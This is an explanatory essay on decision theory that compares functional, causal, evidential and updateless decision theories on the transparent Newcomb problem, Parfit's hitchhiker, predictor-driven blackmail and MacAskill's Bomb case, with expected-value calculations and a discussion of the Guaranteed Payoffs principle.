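The wording of the predictor's rule matters. In some versions, the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to one-box, but the rule doesn't specify what the agent will see when choosing. No predictor could follow that rule with an agent who would take both boxes if box B were full and only box B if it were empty, because either forecast would be wrong. Drescher's rule avoids this problem because the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to two full boxes. The agent's response to an empty box B doesn't affect the forecast, so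 even an FDT agent takes the $1,000 if box B is empty.

### What the policy is worth

Leaving the $1,000 does an agent no good once she can see the million. The case for leaving it depends on ex ante value. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever policy the agent has, and that the agent takes both boxes when she sees that box B is empty. Her two policies for full boxes are then worth:

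- leaving box A: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If the predictor is right with probability r, the policies are equally good when

```
1,000,000r + 1,000(1 − r) = 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r
r = 1,000,000 / 1,999,000 ≈ 0.50025
```

So leaving box A is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time. The threshold was slightly higher with the closed box, at 50.05%, because a one-boxer whom the predictor misjudged left with nothing. Here she can see that box B is empty and take the $1,000.

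An FDT agent does these sums while she is looking at the million. She doesn't doubt her eyes, but, as in counterfactual mugging, she still counts the possibility that her observation has ruled out. If her decision function gave the output "two-box" on seeing two full boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen it, and box B would probably have been empty. (Yudkowsky and Soares write q for the chance that she takes both boxes on seeing an empty one, which makes the value of two-boxing $10,010 + q × $990. They misprint the first term as "$110,00".)

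In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares denies that he personally controls the past. He says the box in Newcomb's problem is full "because The Algorithm one-boxes". In his view, he is a person built around one instance of that algorithm, and the predictor looked at another instance.

Two-boxers do better if we compare only people who see the same thing. Of 1,000 agents who would leave box A, about 990 find both boxes full, and each of them leaves with $1,000,000. Of 1,000 who would take both, about 10 find both full, and each of them leaves with $1,001,000, more than anyone else gets. When the box was closed, Ahmed could compare people who knew the same things when they chose, and the one-boxers came out ahead. Here the same kind of comparison favors the two-boxers, so a defender of FDT has to count people who see an empty box when she advises someone who sees a full one.

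CDT and EDT agents can end up leaving the $1,000 if the predictor forecasts by simulating them, because an agent who sees two full boxes may then wonder whether she is the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) works through this idea for the closed box. The agent is assumed to think it equally likely that she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put in the million, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

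*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* extends the argument to boxes the agent can see into. She stands to gain a thousand times as much as she could lose, so a chance of being simulated above roughly one in a thousand is enough to justify leaving the money she sees. But the argument works only if a simulated agent would care how much money the real one gets and the predictor uses something that the agent could mistake for herself. The theories still disagree about what an agent should do if she knows she is real.

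### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people have the opposite intuition about a case from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay when she reaches the city?

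A CDT agent would not pay once she is safe, because paying would gain her nothing. An EDT agent wouldn't pay either, because at that point being $1,000 poorer would just be bad news. If they know this about themselves, neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver detects the lie and leaves them in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so she can promise truthfully and gets the ride.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that paying the driver is "precisely equivalent" to one-boxing when both boxes are full. The payoffs support them:

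| Forecast | What the agent does | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| She will give up $1,000 | Gives it up | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 |
| She will give up $1,000 | Keeps it | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| She will keep $1,000 | Takes box A, or dies in the desert | $1,000 | −$1,000,000 |

Each figure for the boxes is $1,001,000 higher than the hitchhiker's, and adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which policy is better. If the driver is equally reliable with people who would and wouldn't pay, paying is worth −$10,990 on average and refusing is worth −$990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as with the boxes, and the break-even accuracy is again about 50.03%. In general, if a favourable forecast brings a benefit B and the agent must then give up c, giving it up is the better policy when the forecasts are right more often than B / (2B − c).

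The two cases have matching payoffs, but the driver detects lies rather than forecasting what someone will do at a cash machine an hour later. A passenger who sincerely intends to pay and then changes her mind told no lie in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent knows what she would do in the city, which makes an honest promise equivalent to a correct forecast. People who know themselves less well could promise honestly, get the ride and then keep the money without penalty.

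The hitchhiker has also made a promise to someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that these moral overtones may explain why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They also suggest that the reason may be what each story makes vivid, which is death in the desert in one and the abandoned money in the other. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But a two-boxer can explain the difference without admitting confusion. If the hitchhiker minds breaking her promise more than losing $1,000, CDT and EDT agents with her values would pay as well. The two cases are equivalent only for an agent who cares only about the money and her survival, and it is far from clear that people have such an agent in mind when they say the hitchhiker should pay.

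In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz and one of his readers develop an example without the debt. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks him to give $9 back, though he owes her nothing. But he learns that before she paid him, she had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9 when she asked. This amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of $10.

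If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because $11 is more than $10. This is the transparent Newcomb problem with smaller sums. With B at $10 and c at $9, Alice's forecasts would have to be right about 91% of the time. Yet it is hard to feel that Fred ought to pay, even though he has the money because of a correct forecast, just as the hitchhiker is in the city because of one. Some of the intuition in favour of paying the driver seems to come from gratitude and the promise. If so, the hitchhiker case gives limited support to leaving the $1,000, and the case for leaving it must rest on more general arguments.

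### Precommitment, information and money

Yudkowsky and Soares argue first from precommitment. If CDT and EDT agents knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes, they would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, doing so would be worth $979,010. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Binding also takes foresight and may cost money, while an FDT agent gets the same result without either.

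A CDT agent can accept the first step and reject the second. Binding herself before the forecast causes the predictor to fill the box, while leaving the $1,000 after the forecast only makes her $1,000 poorer. The philosophers Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that on this view a rational agent can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares find it hard to believe that the correct theory would allow this, since a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would want to stop following CDT as soon as she could. But she would want to change only how she handles future forecasts, and by her own standards she should still take both boxes whenever the predictor has already made its forecast.

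The argument also covers fewer cases than it appears to. Cooper and colleagues point out that what a CDT agent would commit to depends on when she makes the commitment and how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor bases the forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Nothing the agent does later can affect the forecast, so a CDT agent would never want to bind herself to one-boxing. To get one-boxing from precommitment in this case, a defender has to appeal to a commitment the agent would have made before she existed. Cooper and colleagues therefore use an evidential notion of the best ex ante policy, which a causal decision theorist need not accept.

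Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the value of information. As in Wells's Viewcomb, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B, and they think no fully rational agent would do that.

Under Drescher's rule, though, the blindfold would not help an EDT agent, because the predictor considers what she would do if she saw both boxes full. If she knows that she would take both, she should expect box B to be empty whether or not she looks, and choosing one box blindfolded would be no evidence that box B is full. The argument works only if the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, with or without a blindfold, as Wells's predictor does.

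Even with such a predictor, the argument counts only against EDT. CDT and FDT agents gain nothing from a blindfold, because they make the same choice whether or not they can see into the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that information is a tool, and that an agent who expects to be misled by it can disregard it. But an agent who sees a full box isn't misled. She learns exactly how much she will get from each act, and a critic will wonder why giving that knowledge no weight is an advantage.

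Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on an argument from utility, which they say gives the other two arguments their force. Any predictor who can follow the reasoning so far knows that CDT and EDT agents would take both boxes. Those agents therefore nearly always see an empty box B, while FDT agents nearly always see a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they too feel some temptation to take the extra $1,000, but they reply that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents". They add that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children for the children's good.

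This is awkward for evidential one-boxers, who like to ask why two-boxers aren't rich. With transparent boxes, they aren't rich either.

Schwarz replies that success depends on what one compares. Among agents who see a full box B, CDT agents get $1,000 more than FDT agents. He says that CDT agents also do better when box B is empty, but this is true only if FDT agents leave box A behind in that case too. Under Drescher's rule they take it, so both do equally well.

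Schwarz also calls it standard lore in decision theory that irrationality is sometimes an advantage. A father could hope that his daughter is disposed to pay drivers, because they would then stop for her, and still think that she has no reason to pay once she is in the city. Schwarz thinks the average wealth of FDT agents bears on which rule an engineer should build into an agent before it meets anyone. He doesn't think the answer settles what an agent in front of two full boxes should do, and he doubts that FDT would always be the engineer's best choice.

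### Mechanical blackmail

An agent with two full boxes loses only $1,000 out of more than $1 million by following the best policy. In a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, she can lose almost everything she has at stake by following it.

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that would publish it and do $1,000,000 of damage. Once the program is running, the blackmailer can't stop it, and the agent can stop it only by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to incriminate herself for nothing, so she runs the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving a blackmail letter. The program sends the letter automatically, and the agent has just received it.

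Because the program runs automatically, the agent needn't wonder whether the blackmailer would carry out the threat. Paying also prevents the damage, whereas in the termite letter case it could not help the house. A CDT agent, who refused to pay in the termite case, therefore pays here, and so does an EDT agent, because each prefers losing $1,000 to losing $1,000,000.

An FDT agent refuses to pay. She reasons that if her decision function outputs "refuse" on receiving the letter, the blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and not run the program. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, people who would refuse never receive a letter. Before the blackmailer made her prediction, CDT and EDT agents would have paid up to $1,000 for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

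If the blackmailer is fallible, refusing carries a risk. Let e be the chance that she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. A refuser then loses e × $1,000,000 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that an agent whose policy is to pay always gets the letter, so that agent loses $1,000. Refusing is the better policy only if e is below 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example on each side of this threshold. If the error rate is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in her hands, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. They say that she would pay if the chance of error were "0.011%". By their own figures this must be a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.

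| Chance that a refuser gets a letter | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuses |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pays |
| 1% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Pays |

So FDT agents sometimes give in to blackmail. An FDT agent pays a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, as the predictor is in Newcomb's problem. For the agent to refuse, the blackmailer has to be much more accurate than the driver in the desert has to be for the passenger to pay. In the desert, a correct forecast saves the life of a passenger who would pay, and a mistaken one kills her, so the driver only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. In the blackmail case, a correct forecast saves a refuser $1,000 and a mistaken one costs her $1,000,000, so correct forecasts have to outnumber mistakes by about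 a thousand to one.

Suppose the blackmailer considers a million people who would refuse, and misjudges 0.09% of them. She runs the program on 900 people, who lose $900 million in total. If all million would pay, she would write to them all and collect $1 billion. Refusing therefore saves an average of $100 per person. A CDT agent points out that each of the 900 could have avoided losing $1,000,000 by sending $1,000. A defender of FDT answers that if their decision function had led them to pay, it would have led the other 999,100 to pay too, and the blackmailer would have written to everyone.

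### Ruin for the sake of a dollar

In Schwarz's case, the blackmailer demands much less, a single payment of $1, to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin the victim if it became public. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but sometimes makes mistakes. The victim is certain that he will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would be useless as a signal to future blackmailers.

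Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, and he calls FDT's recommendation to refuse "insane". The victim would probably not have received the threat if he were the kind of person who refuses, but Schwarz asks how that could be relevant now, writing, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also objects that the value FDT assigns to refusing comes from situations in which nobody demands money and the agent has nothing to refuse.

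One of Schwarz's readers objects that FDT agents would in fact pay. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens people without regard to what they would do, a small enough demand is worth meeting. The sums bear this out to some extent. Let f be the chance that the blackmailer threatens a refuser, and let g be the chance that he threatens a payer. Refusing is the better policy only if

```
f × damage < g × demand
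```

A smaller demand therefore makes refusing harder to justify. If the demand is $1, ruin costs $1,000,000, and everyone who would pay gets a threat, then refusing is justified only if f is below one in a million. Suppose the victim thought, before hearing from the blackmailer, that there was a one in a thousand chance the blackmailer threatens everybody. Refusing would then cost about $1,000 on average, compared with $1 for paying, so an FDT agent would pay. Real blackmailers are far too unreliable for FDT agents to risk ruin over a dollar.

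But Schwarz correctly answers that, at some level of reliability short of perfection, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1. If f is one in ten million, refusing costs ten cents on average and paying costs a dollar. The example is far-fetched, but so is Newcomb's problem, and a theory of rational choice should give acceptable advice in both.

A blogger who writes as omnizoid offers a similar case, with an error rate of one in a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros). Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, points out that omnizoid's description is ambiguous. It gives the chance that a threatened person would refuse to pay, which could be tiny because the blackmailer is a superb predictor, or because he threatens everyone and hardly anybody refuses. If he threatens everyone, f equals g and FDT agents pay. Heighn takes omnizoid to mean that the blackmailer runs the victim's decision procedure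 and threatens those whose procedure outputs "pay".

On that reading, Heighn defends refusing. A refuser has one chance in a googol of losing the equivalent of $1,000,000, which is far better than a near certainty of losing $1. Heighn answers the objection that the victim has already received the threat by arguing that the victim first decides in the blackmailer's head, when the blackmailer works out what the victim will do. If the victim refuses there, the blackmailer almost certainly makes no threat. Heighn also suggests asking which theory you would want to run if you knew you might meet this blackmailer.

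Schwarz can agree that one would want to run FDT, but he denies that this settles what to do after the threat has arrived. Heighn's first reply is more relevant because it concerns the decision itself, but it depends on counting the blackmailer's calculation and the victim's deliberation as a single decision. A CDT agent sees them as two events, only one of which she can still affect.

Some defenders go further and argue that the situation can't arise. If the blackmailer were infallible, it would be contradictory for a refuser to have received a threat, and how well FDT agents do in contradictory situations doesn't matter. Schwarz blocks this reply by making the blackmailer fallible. A defender can then say only that the situation is very rare. That is a good reason for someone who hasn't yet met the blackmailer to adopt a policy of refusing, but it doesn't help the rare person who has already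 received the threat.

A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes another reply, from a LessWrong user called dxu, who argues that the victim can't assume he is real. He may be a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculations. If he refuses, he probably is one, and his refusal keeps the real person from ever receiving a threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that no decision of his could make him merely hypothetical. He sees what dxu is getting at but finds no argument that it matters to rational choice.

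If the blackmailer runs a detailed simulation, the victim might reasonably share dxu's doubt. Yet this doubt helps less than it does with the transparent boxes. Suppose the victim expects to pay and thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated. Refusing would save the real person $1 if the victim is simulated but ruin the victim if he is real, so by CDT's method he should still pay. Only someone who already expects to refuse can conclude that he is almost certainly in a simulation.

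Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it is odd to refuse a blackmailer whose program is already running, and that enough odd advice might be evidence against FDT. Schwarz admits that he can't prove from neutral premises that one should pay the dollar. He would rather design an agent with enough pride to refuse, which changes the agent's desires but not CDT. The philosopher William MacAskill has tried to make the objection more decisive with a general principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, and a case in which the agent can see a bomb in the box that FDT tells her to take.

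## What does each theory say when one box holds a visible bomb?

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains a case called Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and has to take one. If she takes Left, which contains a live bomb, she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out whether the agent would choose Left or Right. She put a bomb in Left if she forecast Right, and nothing there if she forecast Left. Her forecasts fail only once in a trillion trillion (10^24) cases. She left a note saying that she had forecast Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

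The agent has a happy life and is the last person in the universe. She knows she will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice, so she can't take Left to build a reputation or influence a later predictor.

A CDT agent takes Right. The bomb is in Left whatever she does, so taking Left would kill her and taking Right would cost her $100. An EDT agent also takes Right, because she has already seen the bomb and choosing Left would give her no evidence that the box is empty.

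According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes Left while looking at the bomb, because she compares what would follow from each output of her decision function. If the output were "Left", the predictor's simulation, which ran the same function, would also have chosen Left. The predictor would then have left the box empty, and she could take it for free. If the output were "Right", there would be a bomb and she would pay $100. MacAskill finds this choice much less plausible than even the worst advice of CDT or EDT, and he argues that it violates Guaranteed Payoffs.

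This derivation ignores the predictor's rare mistakes. It also assumes something about what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify.

### The average cost of taking Left

Suppose the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left, just as the real agent does. In that case, the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to a visible bomb. Let e be the chance that such a forecast is wrong, and let D be the disutility of burning to death, in dollars. For example, D is $10 million for someone who would pay at most $100 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of burning to death.

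An agent whose policy is to take Left even if she sees a bomb in it will usually find the box empty, because the predictor will have foreseen her choice. She then takes it and pays nothing. With probability e, the predictor is wrong and she burns, so the policy's expected loss is eD.

An agent whose policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb will usually find one and pay $100. With probability e, the predictor wrongly expects her to take Left, and she finds an empty box that she can take for free. Her policy costs 100(1 − e) on average. Taking Left is therefore the better policy only if

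```
eD < 100(1 − e)
D < 100(1 − e) / e
```

With MacAskill's error rate, the limit on D is about $10^26, roughly a trillion times the world's yearly economic output. If eight billion people whose policy is to take Left each played once a second, the first of them would burn after about four million years on average.

If D is $10 million, the policies compare like this:

| Chance of a wrong forecast | Average cost of taking Left | Average cost of taking Right | What an FDT agent does |
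|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^24 | $10^-17 | $100 | Takes Left |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $99.9999 | Takes Left |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $99.999 | Takes Right |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $99.99 | Takes Right |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $99 | Takes Right |

The FDT agent switches from Right to Left when the predictor's error rate falls below about 1 in 100,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Newcomb's problem, she takes Right unless D is below $9,900. As with the mechanical blackmailer, she accepts the risk only if the predictor is extremely accurate.

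Some people would say that no sum of money could make up for any chance of burning to death. For them D is infinite, and an FDT agent with their preferences takes Right at every error rate above zero. But she would also have to refuse $100 to cross a quiet street if crossing added any risk of dying in a fire.

Bomb differs from the transparent Newcomb problem in who benefits from the policy. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an FDT agent who leaves the $1,000 behind usually sees a full box and goes home with a million dollars. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left sees a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. Her policy saves $100 for those who see an empty box and kills those who see a bomb.

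Here e is the chance that someone who would take Left finds a bomb anyway, which may differ from the predictor's overall failure rate. Most people would take Right on seeing a bomb and Left on seeing an empty box, so either prediction about them would come true. A predictor who put a bomb in every Left box would therefore always be right about them. If one person in 10^24 took Left regardless, this predictor would fail once in 10^24 cases, as in MacAskill's description. Yet everyone who would take Left would burn, and an FDT agent who knew this would take Right. FDT gives the verdict MacAskill describes only if the predictor is just as accurate about the rare people who would take Left. Heighn found a similar ambiguity in omnizoid's blackmail case.

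### What did the simulated agent see?

A commenter on MacAskill's post considers the possibility that the simulated agent saw no bomb. In that case, the predictor forecast what the agent would do if Left were empty. She would take Left because it is free, so an accurate predictor would forecast Left and leave the box empty. If the agent nevertheless sees a bomb, the predictor has made a rare mistake. The forecast didn't depend on how the agent would respond to a bomb, so she gains nothing by taking Left now. A UDT agent takes Right, as does an FDT agent who treats her responses to seeing a bomb and seeing no bomb as separate outputs.

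Since an agent can respond in one way to a bomb and in another way to an empty box, she has four policies to choose from. Their average costs depend on what the simulated agent saw:

| If she sees a bomb | If Left is empty | Cost if the simulated agent saw a bomb | Cost if the simulated agent saw no bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | eD | eD |
| Right | Left | 100(1 − e) | 100e |
| Right | Right | 100 | 100 |
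| Left | Right | 100(1 − e) + eD | (1 − e)D + 100e |

With an error rate of 1 in 10^24 and D at $10 million, always taking Left is the cheapest policy if the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she saw no bomb, the cheapest policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb and Left otherwise, at an average cost of $10^-22. People who find FDT's supposed advice absurd therefore already have the best policy for the version in which the simulated agent saw no bomb.

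A predictor might instead try to show the simulated agent whatever the real one will see. Another commenter objects that this makes the prediction circular, because what the real agent sees depends on the predicted choice, and that choice may depend on what the agent sees. If an agent would take Right on seeing a bomb and Left on seeing an empty box, either prediction would come true. The predictor needs another rule for choosing between them, which MacAskill doesn't supply.

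Let q be the chance that she forecasts Right for such a person. That person pays 100q on average, while someone who always takes Left pays eD. If the predictor always forecasts Left, q is zero and being willing to take the bomb gains nothing. But if D is $10 million and e is 1 in 10^24, always taking Left is cheaper whenever q exceeds 10^-19. The verdict can therefore depend on a tiny difference in how the predictor breaks ties.

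*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) includes a cleaner version, named Bomb*, that doesn't leave the reader to guess what the predictor forecast. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. There is no note, and the predictor need not use a simulation. Right contains a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up, instead of costing $100. Evaluated before the forecast, a policy of taking Right almost certainly means hours of cleaning, while a policy of taking Left carries a 1 in 10^24 chance of burning to death. An FDT agent who prefers that risk to the cleaning takes Left even when she sees the bomb, which is the verdict MacAskill describes.

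### Could the agent be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) accepts that FDT agents take Left but denies that they do so knowing they will burn. It argues that the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one, because if she could, the two might choose differently and the simulation would not reliably predict the real choice. When the simulated agent takes Left, nobody burns, and the predictor leaves the real Left box empty.

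The essay illustrates this with two identical rooms. Omega, a common name in this field for a powerful predictor, tosses a fair coin and puts a sleeping person in one room on heads and in the other on tails. She wakes and may take a box that holds $10,000 on heads and a $100 fine on tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. It doesn't help to ask whether she should take the box if the coin landed tails, because she doesn't know how it landed and so can't act on the answer. The essay claims that asking what to do about a real bomb is the same mistake.

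As with the transparent boxes, this doubt could give even a CDT agent a reason to take Left if she cares about the real person. But a simulated agent who takes Left saves the real one only $100, while a real agent who takes it loses nearly D. If D is $10 million, she should take Left only if she is about 100,000 times as likely to be simulated as real. Like the blackmail victim who wondered whether he was real, she can be that confident only if she already expects to make the riskier choice, which here is Left.

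A commenter on the essay proposes that the predictor study the agent's brain instead of simulating her. The agent then has no particular reason to think she is simulated, but the commenter expects that FDT would still tell her to take Left. If studying her brain would reveal how her decision function responds to a bomb, the expected losses, judged before the prediction is made, are the same as in the original case. FDT's advice doesn't depend on her doubting that she is real, so a defender can't use that doubt to make the advice acceptable in every version of the case.

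Uncertainty about being real doesn't always favour Left either. The commenter who distinguished what the simulated agent might have seen also imagines an agent who cares only about herself, whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. She takes Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is simulated, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, whichever box she takes.

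UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks which person is "me", so a UDT agent has to care about her copies. The commenter considers this a problem for applying UDT to people but not to AI systems, whose designers need not give them such selfish values. A second commenter replied that even the selfish agent would want to commit to taking Left before she opened her eyes. But the second commenter agreed that taking Right seems rational for her, since she made no such commitment.

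### An agent who does the opposite

Since the boxes are open, the agent learns the predictor's forecast before she acts. Suppose she always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. If she sees a bomb, she knows that the predictor expected her to take Right, so she takes Left. If Left is empty, she takes Right and pays $100.

This is a terrible policy, but it guarantees that if the predictor forecasts which box the agent will actually take and then reveals the forecast, the forecast will be wrong. More computing power wouldn't help the predictor, and the agent doesn't need any mysterious free will. An engineer could get the same result with a lamp that flashes green whenever someone types "red" and red whenever someone types "green". Anyone who understood the wiring could predict the lamp's colour, as long as she didn't type her prediction.

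Removing the note wouldn't help the predictor, because the agent could still see whether there was a bomb. If the boxes were closed, the agent would have only the note as evidence. A commenter on the 2025 essay calculates how often the predictor could then leave a truthful note. Let n be the chance that the predictor leaves a note and t the chance that a note is truthful. A contrary agent acts against the prediction in every truthful note, so the predictor is wrong in at least n × t of all cases. To keep her error rate at 1 in 10^24, the predictor can leave this agent a truthful note in no more than 1 in 10^24 cases.

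The predictor can avoid the problem as Drescher's does, by forecasting the agent's response to only one observation, which in Bomb* is a visible bomb. She correctly forecasts that a contrary agent would take Left on seeing a bomb, so she leaves the box empty. The agent then takes Right, but the forecast is still correct because it covered only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. An FDT agent who always takes Left is even easier to predict, because the predictor can show her an empty box and truthfully tell her that she will take Left.

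In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, Armstrong (2026) applies similar reasoning to the note. If the predictor simulates the agent reading the note, she has to write it before she knows what the agent will do. Whether there is a bomb depends on the simulation's result, so the note can't reliably tell the agent whether there is one. Armstrong's predictor instead asks what the agent would do after finding a particular note. She leaves that note and a bomb if the agent would take Right, and leaves neither if the agent would take Left.

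Armstrong argues that, on this reading, Bomb has the same structure as a ransomware attack. Like the mechanical blackmailer, the criminal attacks only if he predicts that his victim would pay $100 to recover a company's encrypted data. An unsuccessful attack would cost him money and might attract the police.

The comparison makes the threat easier to understand, but it also adds a motive. The criminal attacks people who pay because he profits from them, and a policy of refusing removes his reason to attack. MacAskill's predictor, who is dead, gains nothing from the $100 in Bomb. This difference doesn't matter to an FDT agent, because her calculations depend only on how the predictor's actions vary with her policy. But a reader who approves of refusing to pay criminals may be reacting partly to the criminal's motive, and that part of the reaction doesn't apply to Bomb.

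### If the predictor never makes mistakes

MacAskill gives the predictor a tiny error rate, so someone can see a bomb and still take Left. If the predictor is perfect and forecasts the agent's response to a bomb, nobody can do both. A policy of taking Left then costs nothing, however terrible burning would be, while taking Right costs $100. FDT and UDT therefore still favour Left, and nobody who follows them ever burns.

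It is now hard to say what the agent should do when she sees the bomb, because seeing it guarantees that she will take Right. An EDT agent who knows this can't calculate the value of taking Left, since she would have to condition on something she gives probability zero. CDT and FDT agents can still calculate it, but both have to suppose something they know to be false. The CDT agent holds the bomb fixed and concludes that she would burn if she took Left, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The FDT agent keeps the predictor perfect and supposes that the box is empty, although she can see the bomb.

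We can still ask what the agent's decision function should output when it sees a bomb, because the predictor needs the answer even if no real agent ever sees one. If the output is "Left", the real agent will find an empty box. Some defenders of FDT therefore claim that taking Left is the correct decision, and also that anyone who really faces the bomb will take Right. Critics think these claims contradict each other. They are consistent if the first is about which decision function is best to have and the second is about which agents will ever see a bomb, but then the first is useless as advice to someone who is already looking at one.

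Abram Demski, who defends UDT, suggested in his comments on MacAskill's post that any decision problem should come with a definite way of putting agents into it. He calls this the problem's construction and judges agents by how well they do across all the situations it can lead to. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left faces a bomb only if the predictor errs, which happens one time in 10^24. With a perfect predictor, no such agent could face a bomb, so the construction breaks down for them.

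Demski thinks this can be a point in a theory's favour, since its followers make some bad situations impossible. He cites MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) for other examples. In that exchange, a correspondent more familiar with game theory agrees that problems with strong predictors need a fuller description, and guesses that game theorists would then get the right answer.

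A fuller description settles what a perfect predictor can do, but it doesn't remove MacAskill's objection to FDT. Unless the predictor is perfect, someone who would take Left can see a bomb, and it makes sense to ask what she should do. A lower error rate makes this situation rarer, but FDT still recommends Left, which harms anyone in it.

### Which details matter?

The FDT agent takes Left because the predictor forecast her response to a visible bomb and would not have put a bomb in the box if that forecast had been "Left". If the predictor considered only her response to an empty box, or put the bomb in regardless of the forecast, an FDT agent would take Right. Demski points out that CDT and EDT agents would see no difference between this problem and one in which someone simply told the agent that Left would kill her and Right would cost $100. An FDT agent would regard the two problems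 as very different, because in the second no forecast depends on what she does.

The predictor must also be accurate enough for the stakes, and the agent must be confident that it is. With D at $10 million, a chance above about 1 in 100,000 that the predictor plants bombs for everyone would make an FDT agent take Right. A real person who had always intended to take Left and then saw a bomb would have good reason to doubt what she had heard about the predictor. The essay on commitment theory acknowledges this and adds that in real life she should wonder whether she had gone mad. MacAskill's agent can't doubt the predictor's accuracy in this way, because he stipulates it.

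Bomb* shows that the simulation and the note aren't needed for the verdict. The empty universe doesn't produce it either, though it rules out some ordinary reasons for taking Left. The horror of burning to death makes the advice harder to accept, but it also gives an FDT agent more reason to take Right, because a larger D means that the predictor has to be more accurate for FDT to recommend Left. Armstrong objects to thought experiments in which one stake is much larger than the other, because they tempt people to choose the safe option out of fear.

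A commenter on MacAskill's post makes a similar complaint. He imagines a button that pays $100 but has a 1 in 10^24 chance of burning whoever presses it. He thinks most people wouldn't press it, although no predictor is involved and people accept far greater risks for less money. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor make more mistakes.

With the fine, taking Left is the better policy if the predictor's error rate is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. If it is right 99% of the time, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, and the policy of taking Right costs $99. So an FDT agent who sees the fine in Left takes Left anyway, and pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100 by taking Right.

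## Can it be right to choose what you know is worse?

With a $1,000 fine in place of the bomb, FDT's advice is less shocking, but the agent still takes a box that she knows is worse. MacAskill thinks no plausible theory can recommend this, whatever the stakes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he proposes that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. He says she doesn't need expected utility theory because she has no uncertain outcomes to average over.

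His argument against FDT then runs as follows:

1. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should take the act that brings her the most utility.
2. The agent in Bomb is certain that Left contains a live bomb, that she will burn to death if she takes Left, and that she will lose $100 if she takes Right.
3. She would much rather lose $100 than burn to death.
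4. FDT tells her to take Left.
5. So FDT sometimes tells agents to do what they should not do.

The argument is valid, so a defender of FDT has to reject a premise. Hardly anyone would deny that burning is worse than losing $100. Whether FDT recommends Left in the original case depends on what the predictor forecast, but FDT does recommend Left in the cleaned-up version, Bomb*. The remaining options are to deny that the agent is certain or to reject the principle itself.

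### Is anyone ever certain?

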